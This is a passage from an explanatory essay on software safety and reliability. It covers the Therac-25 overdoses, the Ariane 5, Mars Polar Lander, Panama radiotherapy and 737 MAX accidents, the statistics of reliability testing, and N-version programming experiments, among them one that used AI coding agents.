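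Researchers could also treat safety within the mathematics of reliability. *Building safe software* describes a then-new dissertation by Friedman that added a "penalty cost" to each failure. In the simplest such model, if failures occur at a rate of λ per hour and cost *c* on average, the expected cost over *t* hours is λ*ct*. The model would rate a program that often misprints a date as worse than one that rarely does, and one that sometimes releases toxic gas as far worse than either. But it would have assigned no cost to the reactor's freezing rule, because the program was obeying its requirements and so had not failed.

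In her course outline, Leveson accepts that safety, reliability, availability and security can all be grouped as dependability. She treats safety separately because it can conflict with the other qualities, and engineers need to find and resolve those conflicts before they write the software. For example, a munition designed for reliability fires despite several faults, while one designed for safety does not fire if there is even a single fault. If the contract specifies only a dependable weapon, the designer still has to choose between the two, and may do so without telling anyone.

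Treating safety separately also makes someone responsible for it. The outline describes a software safety group that takes part in every design review and keeps a record of each hazard until someone has dealt with it. Laprie and Costes's scheme does not rule out such a group, so the two views are easier to combine than the argument over headings might suggest. Leveson also still used some of the older vocabulary. *Building safe software* introduces its whole research program as a "new approach to reliability" that considers reliability "in a less absolute sense."

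## Did unreliable software cause the Therac-25 overdoses?

Leveson's survey appeared in June 1986, during what observers later called the worst series of radiation accidents in the history of medical accelerators. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine is known to have given massive overdoses to six people. Most early accounts blamed only a software error. Leveson and Turner (1993) gave a much fuller account in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, using lawsuits, letters and regulators' internal memos. Their evidence has gaps because the manufacturer treated its software design as proprietary, and they could not learn anything about the background of the one programmer who wrote the code.

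### One machine, two treatments

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, began selling the Therac-25 in late 1982. Clinics installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. The machine accelerates electrons into a narrow beam, which is dangerous to living tissue until something spreads it out or converts it. It offers two kinds of treatment:

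- **Electron mode**, for tumors near the surface. Magnets spread the beam over the treatment area.
- **X-ray mode**, for deeper tumors. The beam strikes a target, which produces X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens them out. The filter absorbs so much that the beam current has to be about 100 times as strong as in electron mode.

The magnets, target and filter sit on a turntable, which rotates the right equipment into the beam's path. In a third position, a mirror and an ordinary light show the operator where the beam will strike, and the beam should stay off. The main hazard is firing a beam of X-ray strength while the turntable is in the wrong position.

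The older Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits to guard against this, and its computer only made the machine more convenient to use. On the Therac-25, AECL made the computer responsible for moving the turntable and checking its position, and decided not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards. It also reused some software from the Therac-20 and the even older Therac-6.

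### The six known overdoses

A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people exposed.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip | Unknown |
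| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No estimate | Survived with scars and a minor disability | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months | Editing error |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000, perhaps 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks | Editing error |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of related complications | Counter error |

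The doses are very uncertain. When clinics later simulated the faults, the results varied enormously from one machine to another.

For nearly a year, AECL maintained that the machine could not overdose a patient. After the Marietta accident, the clinic's physicist asked whether the electron beam could come on without the magnets spreading it, and AECL's engineers called back three days later to say no. In Yakima, a patient's skin reddened in parallel stripes. The staff X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the pattern. AECL sent the clinic two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not be responsible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it already knew about the one in Hamilton.

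### Tyler, March 1986

The patient was having his ninth treatment after surgery to remove a tumor from his back. His prescription was 180 rads in electron mode. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other entries. The screen showed that the settings were "verified" and the beam was ready.

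The program, however, had started preparing the machine for X-rays as soon as it had a mode and an energy. Setting the bending magnets, which steer the beam, took about eight seconds, and the program spent this time in a series of short waits. It checked for corrections only while a certain flag was on, and a bug turned the flag off at the end of the first wait, so the program missed any correction made during the later waits. When the magnets were ready, it checked whether the cursor had ever reached the bottom line of the screen. If it had, the program treated the operator's entry as finished and moved on.

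Meanwhile, another part of the program had read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and apparently no part of the program compared the two. Programmers call this kind of error a race condition, because the outcome depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks finish. Experienced operators were more likely to trigger it because they typed faster.

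The operator pressed "B" to turn the beam on. After a moment the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54". The only explanation on a sheet attached to the machine was that this was a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units of the 202 she had requested, which suggested an underdose, but this reading was far too low because the beam had overwhelmed the ion chambers, the sensors that measure the dose.

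The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as operators normally did when the machine paused. The patient had felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. She couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

The machine stopped so often that operators had learned to expect it, which helps explain why they pressed "P". Leveson and Turner report that a therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. She had also heard about "so many safety mechanisms" in training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

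Four months before this accident, Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, so that an operator could not continue by pressing one key. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could continue this way from five to three. The change the regulator requested would not have prevented the first dose in Tyler, but it might well have prevented the second.

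AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical fault, which an outside firm ruled out. The clinic resumed treatments on April 7. Four days later, the same operator corrected the same slip for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until he could produce the error at will. When an AECL engineer still could not reproduce it, Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

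### The counter at Yakima

The January 1987 overdose at Yakima had a different cause. The operator had used the turntable's mirror position to line up the patient. He then gave the "set" command, which should have rotated the turntable into position for X-rays.

During preparation, the program ran a setup test several hundred times, adding 1 to a counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 returned it to zero, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass.

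The operator happened to give the command at exactly that moment. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path and neither the X-ray target nor the spreading magnets in place. The mirror position had no ion chamber, so the console showed no dose. After five or six seconds the machine paused, and the operator pressed "P". The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

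AECL's correction was simple. Instead of adding 1 on each pass, the program would set the variable to a fixed number other than zero.

### The manufacturer's probabilities

AECL had analyzed the machine's hazards in March 1983, more than two years before the first known overdose. It stated in the ground rules for its fault tree that any remaining software errors "are not included in the analysis", and it attributed computer mistakes to faulty hardware and to random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

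The tree nevertheless contained boxes labeled "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 100 billion), and "Computer selects wrong mode", with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL's report did not justify either number. They might have been reasonable estimates of how often stray noise would flip the wrong bit, but they could not account for an operator correcting a letter within eight seconds. A teaching case from the Online Ethics Center points out that a fault tree containing only items that wear out or break really measures a system's reliability.

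After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected that one of the three small switches that sensed the turntable's position had briefly failed. It could not reproduce the failure and told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. It still redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", meaning that the hazard was at least 100,000 times less likely. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL multiplied the switch's failure probability, typically about 10⁻⁵, by those of the other interlocks. This calculation would have been valid only if a switch had caused the accident and no software error could bypass all the interlocks together.

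The number also directly affected safety. Yakima's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out a malfunction in the 1985 case partly because of the claimed improvement.

In its new analysis after the accidents, AECL assumed from the software's past performance that software events would occur once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the 1983 figure of 10⁻¹¹ was also an hourly rate, the new one was ten million times as high. The new rate was more realistic but still crude, because AECL applied it to every kind of software error. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car.

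### The case for blaming the software

The program had coding errors, and without them the two Tyler overdoses and the second one at Yakima would not have happened. AECL seems to have written down very little about what the software was supposed to do, but an operator who corrects an entry can reasonably expect the machine to act on the correction, so the software failed in the ordinary sense. Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25 accidents "fairly unique" in involving coding errors, because most computer-related accidents have involved faulty requirements instead.

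The causes of the other three overdoses are less certain. An FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second one at Yakima, but nobody could confirm this.

AECL's working methods made such errors likely. One person wrote the program over several years in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. Several tasks ran at once and shared the same memory without reliable coordination. AECL did most of its testing on the complete machine and only a "small amount" on a simulator. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when questioned, he said he meant hours of use.

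Even so, Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 book *Safeware*, describes the software as "highly reliable". It had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this as a sign that the software was safe.

Whether the software was unreliable depends on the standard. Suppose, for illustration, that clinics gave 30,000 treatments and that software errors caused all six overdoses. The rate would be 1 in 5,000 treatments, which might be excellent for a word processor. But the first Tyler patient was prescribed 6,000 rads over about 33 treatments. At this rate, a patient having that many would face about a 1 in 150 risk of a massive overdose. A reliability engineer could fairly argue that the software was not reliable enough for the job.

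The machine as a whole was also unreliable in a more ordinary way, since it kept interrupting treatments. The interruptions were usually harmless, and operators got used to pressing "P" without investigating. If the machine had rarely stopped, Malfunction 54 might have alarmed the operator in Tyler.

### The same error in the Therac-20

The best evidence against blaming the software alone comes from the University of Chicago, where a radiation therapy center used a Therac-20 to teach students. Whenever a new class started, the machine's fuses and breakers began to trip, sometimes three times a week. After a while the trouble would stop for months.

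Frank Borger, the center's physicist, heard about the Tyler accidents and investigated. He found that new students made many mistakes at the console and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses. The cause was the same software error as in Tyler, but the Therac-20 had independent circuits that kept the beam from turning on.

This comparison comes close to an experiment because both machines had the same error, which may well have appeared more often in Chicago. The Tyler clinic had used its Therac-25 for two years and treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. The error blew fuses in Chicago and killed two people in Tyler. The machines differed in other ways, but we know how the Therac-20's circuits prevented harm, so the comparison doesn't depend on a statistical difference between two clinics. It applies only to the editing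 error, not to the counter error.

An interlock can also stop errors that nobody has discovered. AECL's first remedy after the Tyler accidents was a letter telling clinics to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. AECL then planned to correct the editing error and make other changes, including adding a circuit that would shut off the beam after one abnormally strong pulse without relying on the software. The clinics did not yet have these changes when the counter error injured the patient in Yakima. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes would have prevented that accident, although nobody knew about the counter error when AECL planned them.

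In February 1987, the FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine use of the machine. The FDA also required a hardware interlock on the turntable. An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that, given the machine's history, other software errors might still cause serious injury. In its final safety analysis, AECL called for ten hardware changes, most importantly interlocks to back up the software. AECL updated the program but considered rewriting it neither necessary nor advisable.

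Correct code would have prevented the three overdoses with known causes, and suitable hardware interlocks probably would have too, so it is misleading to call either the software error or the missing interlock "the" cause. Leveson and Turner object that if software error was the cause, the only remedies are to write perfect software or to use none. They propose designing the machine so that no single software error can be catastrophic. This is a better guide to prevention because a good interlock blocks many routes to an overdose, while correcting one error closes only one. Interlocks can also fail, but an independent one is unlikely to fail when the program does.

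The Therac-25 is strong evidence that the surrounding safeguards determine whether a software error hurts anyone. It also shows that code with a good record in one machine can be deadly in another. But because its software was faulty, the case cannot show that correct software can contribute to an accident. Demonstrating that requires examples in which the program met its requirements.

### Thirty years later

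Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reported that some technical limits had disappeared since the accidents. The Therac-25 had too little memory to keep a detailed record of its own operation, but such records are now common. The difficulty is now finding signs of danger in a huge amount of data before an accident occurs.

Leveson found much less progress in engineering practice. Companies were still replacing hardware safeguards with software and assuming that reused software was safe. Radiation overdoses had continued, and in some of the later accidents the operators could not see or react to the error messages. Some newer systems she reviewed let an operator switch off alarms without any indication to the next operator. Her rule for such controls is that actions leading to a safe state should be easy and actions that can lead to a hazard should be hard. The Therac-25 did the opposite,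 since operators could continue after a malfunction with one press of the "P" key but needed much longer to reset the machine.

Her strongest criticism concerns probabilities. She writes that in 30 years of investigating software-related accidents and reading reports about them, she had always found an earlier risk assessment that had convinced decision makers the accident could not occur. Accident reports cannot show how often such assessments were right, because the reports do not cover systems that never had an accident. But they do show that a very low estimated probability is weak evidence of safety when the calculation leaves out the software, as it did for the Therac-25.

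She also argues that the standards for safety-critical software still focus mainly on whether the code meets its requirements and too little on the requirements themselves, which she still sees as the source of most of the danger.

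## How can an accident happen when the software does what it was specified to do?

The four accidents below are harder to blame on programmers than the Therac-25 overdoses. In three of them, the software responded to its inputs as its specification required, but somebody had made a false assumption about the rocket, the sensors or the crew. The specification's requirements are unclear in the fourth accident, which happened in Panama.

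### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, which was uncrewed, about 40 seconds into the launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the breakup to two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units and their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine, which aligned the sensors before launch, kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this let crews restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, but on Ariane 5 it served no purpose. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large to convert.

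The specification required a unit to respond to any such error by reporting the failure, saving a record of it and shutting down its processor. The backup unit did this, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swiveled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Shutting down makes sense when a part breaks at random, because the other unit is probably healthy, but here both units shut down even though both were healthy.

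The false assumption was that the velocity number would stay within range. Engineers had identified seven numbers that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. To limit the computer's workload, they left the other three, including velocity, unprotected, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For velocity, that was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The companies and agencies involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so a test against those requirements could not reveal the problem. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed it.

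### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was not heard from again. It was not designed to send data during its descent, so investigators had to infer the cause. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) concluded in *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* that the descent engines had probably shut down too early.

The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. A magnetic sensor on each of the three legs signaled contact with the ground, and the computer read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. Two touchdown readings in a row from one leg counted as a landing. But when the legs swung out at about 1,500 meters, the jolt could produce a false signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always spanned two readings, so the program recorded a landing. At 40 meters,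 the program checked for sensors that were stuck on. The false signals had ended long before, so the sensors passed. The program then cut the engines because it had already recorded a landing, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

The false assumption was that two touchdown readings meant the lander had touched down. The requirements for the whole spacecraft guarded against this by prohibiting any use of the sensor data until the lander was close to the surface. The software specification omitted that requirement, so the programmers did not see it there and nobody tested for it. Engineers had seen the false signal in a leg test on 16 June 1997, but two weeks later programmers reviewed the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. For the next lander, they fixed the problem with one line of code that cleared the stored result.

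JPL could not prove that this happened on Mars. But engineers later deployed the next lander's legs twice at Martian temperatures, and each time at least one leg produced a signal long enough to stop the engines.

### Radiotherapy in Panama

Physicists at Panama's national cancer institute used a planning program to calculate how long to irradiate each patient. The program let them trace the outlines of up to four blocks that would shield healthy tissue. In August 2000, after a doctor asked for five blocks, they found that they could trace several together as one, following all the inner edges and then all the outer edges. The program returned the correct time if they traced the two loops in opposite directions, but about twice the correct time if they traced both in the same direction. The diagram on the screen looked normal in both cases, and no warning appeared.

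The International Atomic Energy Agency sent experts to Panama at the government's request. Their report, *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), found that the institute had treated 28 patients using the new method before it discovered the error in March 2001. By the time the experts arrived in May, eight of the patients had died, at least five of them probably from the radiation.

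The physicists assumed that if the program accepted their data, it would calculate correctly. Two of them signed every chart, but they checked only that they had copied the numbers accurately. In November, doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhea in some patients and asked for a review. The physicists checked the charts again and found nothing wrong. Auditors tested the program in February 2001, while the overdoses were under way, but nobody had told them about the new method. Their test cases included a field with one shielding block, and the measured doses were within about 2% of the prescribed ones.

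The manual gave the limit of four blocks but no instructions for tracing them, so it is hard to say whether the program violated its specification. A reasonable critic could call the program defective. Calculating the treatment time by hand would have revealed the error before anyone was hurt.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, 189 of them off Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some maneuvers. Boeing added a program called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor showed that the wing was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. In both crashes the sensor in use read far too high, and MCAS pushed the nose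 down again after the pilots had raised it.

Unlike on Ariane 5, a part had failed, but MCAS responded to the false readings as Boeing had designed it to. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem within seconds and use a standard procedure to switch off the motor that moved the tail. But the faulty sensor also set off several other alerts in the cockpit, and before the first crash the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong.

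Ordinary reliability engineering would have helped here. The software could have compared the two sensors and ignored a reading from one that the other contradicted. Boeing later added such a comparison.

### How common are such accidents?

Four cases cannot show how often such accidents happen. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Leveson blames flawed requirements for almost all software-related accidents of the previous two decades, but gives no count.

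Leveson cites a study by Robyn Lutz of software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz traced the safety-related errors mostly to gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and to misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. This supports Leveson's emphasis on requirements, but the study covers only two spacecraft and only errors caught in testing. Faulty requirements probably account for an even larger share of the errors that escape testing, since testers use the requirements to decide what counts as an error, but Lutz's data cannot confirm this.

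In *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguished between physical causes, software errors and problems in the interaction between people and computers. He found that design faults alone rarely caused a death, and that discussions of safety had concentrated too much on software errors. He considered his data insufficient and called for systematic collection. Martin, reviewing a book in which MacKenzie reprinted the paper, calls the study's terms narrow.

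According to AcaWiki's summary of computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, software errors explained only 10 of several thousand deaths that people had attributed to dependence on computers. The other deaths still happened, so the figure is less reassuring about computerized systems than about programmers.

A few large accidents, and how researchers classify them, can also change such totals a lot. If "several thousand" means 3,000, software errors account for 0.3% of the deaths. Counting the two 737 MAX crashes as software errors would raise that share to about 11%, while counting them as problems between pilots and computers would leave it at 0.3%. Both labels are defensible, since MCAS pushed the nose down and Boeing was relying on the pilots to stop it. The Panama deaths are just as hard to classify.

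A count of deaths also excludes accidents that killed nobody, such as those of Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander, and does not show how many deaths computers prevented. MacKenzie thought computers made people safer in many settings, including automated factories. The available studies make it unlikely that coding errors cause most computer-related deaths, but none gives a reliable figure for how often software that meets its specification contributes to an accident.

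### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow argued that two properties make a system prone to accidents in which no single part is clearly to blame. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, where trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Ariane 5 had both properties. An unneeded alignment routine could disable the guidance units, and the rocket broke up about two seconds after they shut down.

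Leveson argues that software tends to increase both properties. Mechanical linkages limit how many parts of a machine can affect each other, but a program can connect almost any part to any other. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950, and designers must also consider timing and combinations of more than two parts. In Leveson's example, an aircraft's stall warning could come late if the flaps were moving. Each component worked as specified, and the delay arose only from their interaction.

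Perrow concluded that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, however well people run them, and that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power. Adding safeguards may not solve the problem, because each safeguard adds new interactions.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disputed this pessimism. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, and found organizations that ran complex and dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. They attributed this to habits such as constant training, overlapping checks, rewarding people who report their own mistakes, and letting whoever knows most make the decision in an emergency, regardless of rank.

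These studies show that good organizations can do much better than Perrow's theory might suggest. But the researchers chose organizations that already had good records, so the studies do not show how much each habit helped. Some of the systems may also have been less tightly coupled than they seemed. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft miles apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake.

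The two views are most useful for different parts of the problem. No crew, however alert, could have saved Ariane 5 in two seconds. But somebody in Panama had months in which to recalculate a treatment time by hand, and the Mars Polar Lander team could have invited the sensor engineer to the code review. Good habits can therefore help even with a tightly coupled machine, provided people practice them while designing it. These habits may be harder to keep up once a computer handles most of the information. MacKenzie cites Rochlin's warning that intensive computerization changes the relation between people and machines, and notes that operators may keep ultimate control while their responsibility shrinks.

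### Is a wrong requirement itself a failure?

Many engineers would object that a specification has failed if it leads to a crash, so none of this software was reliable in any useful sense. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) defines the related term "dependable" in a similarly broad way, requiring a system to produce the consequences for which it was designed, with no adverse effects, in its intended environment. By that definition, Ariane 5's guidance system was not dependable, even though the same units had worked well on Ariane 4.

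*Dependable Software* distinguishes correctness, which concerns behavior within the specification, from robustness, the ability to prevent damage when people use a system wrongly and outside its specification. By these definitions, the planning program in Panama may have been correct, but it was certainly not robust. This distinction describes the problem well without treating safety as a separate subject.

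Whether Mars Polar Lander's software did what it was specified to do depends on which document is treated as the specification. Leveson writes that each of the lander's components worked as specified. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which reviewed the loss for NASA, likewise found that no software requirement called for clearing false signals. But JPL found that the requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited using the sensor data early. The software therefore met its own specification but violated the spacecraft requirements from which engineers had derived that specification, so Leveson's description is accurate only for the software specification.

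The objection also weakens Leveson's claim that flawed requirements are to blame for almost all software-related accidents. She counts requirements as flawed if they are incomplete, that is, if they leave out behavior needed for safety. After nearly any accident, an investigator can write a requirement that would have prohibited what the software did. If every such omission counts as a flaw, "almost all" is partly a result of the definition. A fairer count would include only accidents in which a tester working from the written specification alone would have approved the software's behavior. Ariane 5's shutdown and Mars Polar Lander's early landing signal would count, but the Therac-25's editing error probably would not, because the machine ignored a corrected entry.

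Even with the changed definition, somebody still has to think of each danger beforehand and may misjudge it. The engineers behind Ariane 5's guidance units considered the velocity value but wrongly concluded that it would stay within range.

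## Can testing show that software is reliable enough?

Even when a program's requirements are right, engineers need to know how often the program will fail to meet them. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that probability applies to software failures as well as to hardware failures. Although a program that handles an input correctly once will do so again if it receives that input in the same state, nobody knows which inputs will come next or which of them will trigger an undiscovered fault, so failures appear random to users.

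Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that a numerical estimate of software reliability also matters in practice when engineers have to show that the risk of a whole system is as low as reasonably practicable. Ashmore thinks they can obtain such an estimate in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

### How much running is enough?

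Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). If it has in fact done so, a high value of λ is hard to believe, because it would have made this record unlikely. The upper bound at confidence *C* is the rate at which the record would have had a probability of only 1 − *C*:

e^(−λ*t*) = 1 − *C*, so λ = −ln(1 − *C*)/*t*.

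If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, we can be 99% confident only that it fails less than about once in 217 hours. The 217 comes from dividing 1,000 by −ln(0.01), which is about 4.6.

The usual target for catastrophic failures in aviation is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one per billion hours. Demonstrating this at 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion failure-free hours, which is about 525,000 years for one copy of the program, or 525 years for a thousand copies running at once. If the program fails once during the test, the total rises to about 6.6 billion hours. If engineers then correct the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

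Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, was ten times as strict. Testing 10,000 copies until the first failure would take 114 years on average. Littlewood and Strigini also published a paper on the problem in 1993. Ladkin and Littlewood cite both papers in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) for the rule that statistical evidence alone is rarely enough.

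Engineers had hoped to save testing time with "reliability growth models", which extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as faults are found and corrected. Butler and Finelli tried such a model on a program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. The trend implied that the program would reach the target after 23 corrections. But the last of these faults would show up so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

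The obstacle is much smaller for a program that acts rarely and is quick to test. If the program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls from 1.14 million years to 16 months. Computing power has also become much cheaper. A million processors could together accumulate 4.6 billion hours of running time in a little over six months.

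But the formula holds only under conditions that more computing power can't guarantee. Ladkin and Littlewood require that test inputs occur with exactly the same frequencies as in future use, that somebody detects every failure, and that the failure rate stays constant. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, which the supplier's operating records would normally leave out. If that combination occasionally occurs in the customer's plant, the program will fail there despite its excellent record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A simulator has the same weakness, since it includes only the conditions its designers thought of. The good record of Ariane 5's inertial units likewise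 came from a different rocket, Ariane 4.

### Can several programs check each other?

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining parts that are individually less reliable. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Separate teams write several programs from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. If each of three programs fails on one run in a million, and they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one run per second, the probability of such a failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the figure could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

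John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested independence directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

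Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on only about 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is far too large to be chance.

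Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a line, considered an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Students at both universities shared faults, and the researchers did not think the specification was to blame.

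Programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a random 10% of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000, and both fail on 1% of 10% of 10%, which is 1 in 10,000. Assuming that the failures are independent would give 1 in a million, which is 100 times too low. A system that fails only when both programs fail is still ten times as reliable as either program alone.

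### What the critics answered

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis called the programming process casual and thought a rigorous one would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. The critics also considered the task too small, since its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 pages in a later UCLA experiment. In that experiment, programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of them was identical.

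Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that UCLA had not reported the data needed to test whether its programs failed independently. They also argued that the longer UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and so left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later ran a similar test on 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures.

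The critics were partly right about testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes twenty programs with 61 distinct faults, of which less than 12% were correlated to some degree. Most of the seven shared faults were trivial, and proper testing easily caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Careful work can therefore remove many of the shared faults, but better programming helps less when every team works from the same ambiguous specification.

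The critics were also right that voting is useful. In Knight and Leveson's own data, majority votes among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, though the expected rate would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently. In their 1986 paper, Knight and Leveson rejected only reliability figures that assume independence, not N-version programming itself. They particularly objected to relying on the method to meet the US aviation standard, which requires that no critical failure be expected in the lifetime of an aircraft model's whole fleet.

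AI coding tools have made the experiment easy to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to agents that used 23 different AI models and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language, the tool or the model did not prevent this.

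Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. However, a single program caused more than half of all the failures, which weakens this evidence for voting. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures per million. The bad program failed on about 1% of inputs, so an acceptance test with 1,000 cases instead of 200 would almost certainly have rejected it.

Experiments like these can disprove independence but can't establish it for highly reliable programs, where it matters most. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, the programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers probably wouldn't see a joint failure in a century of testing.

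### Smaller claims and other evidence

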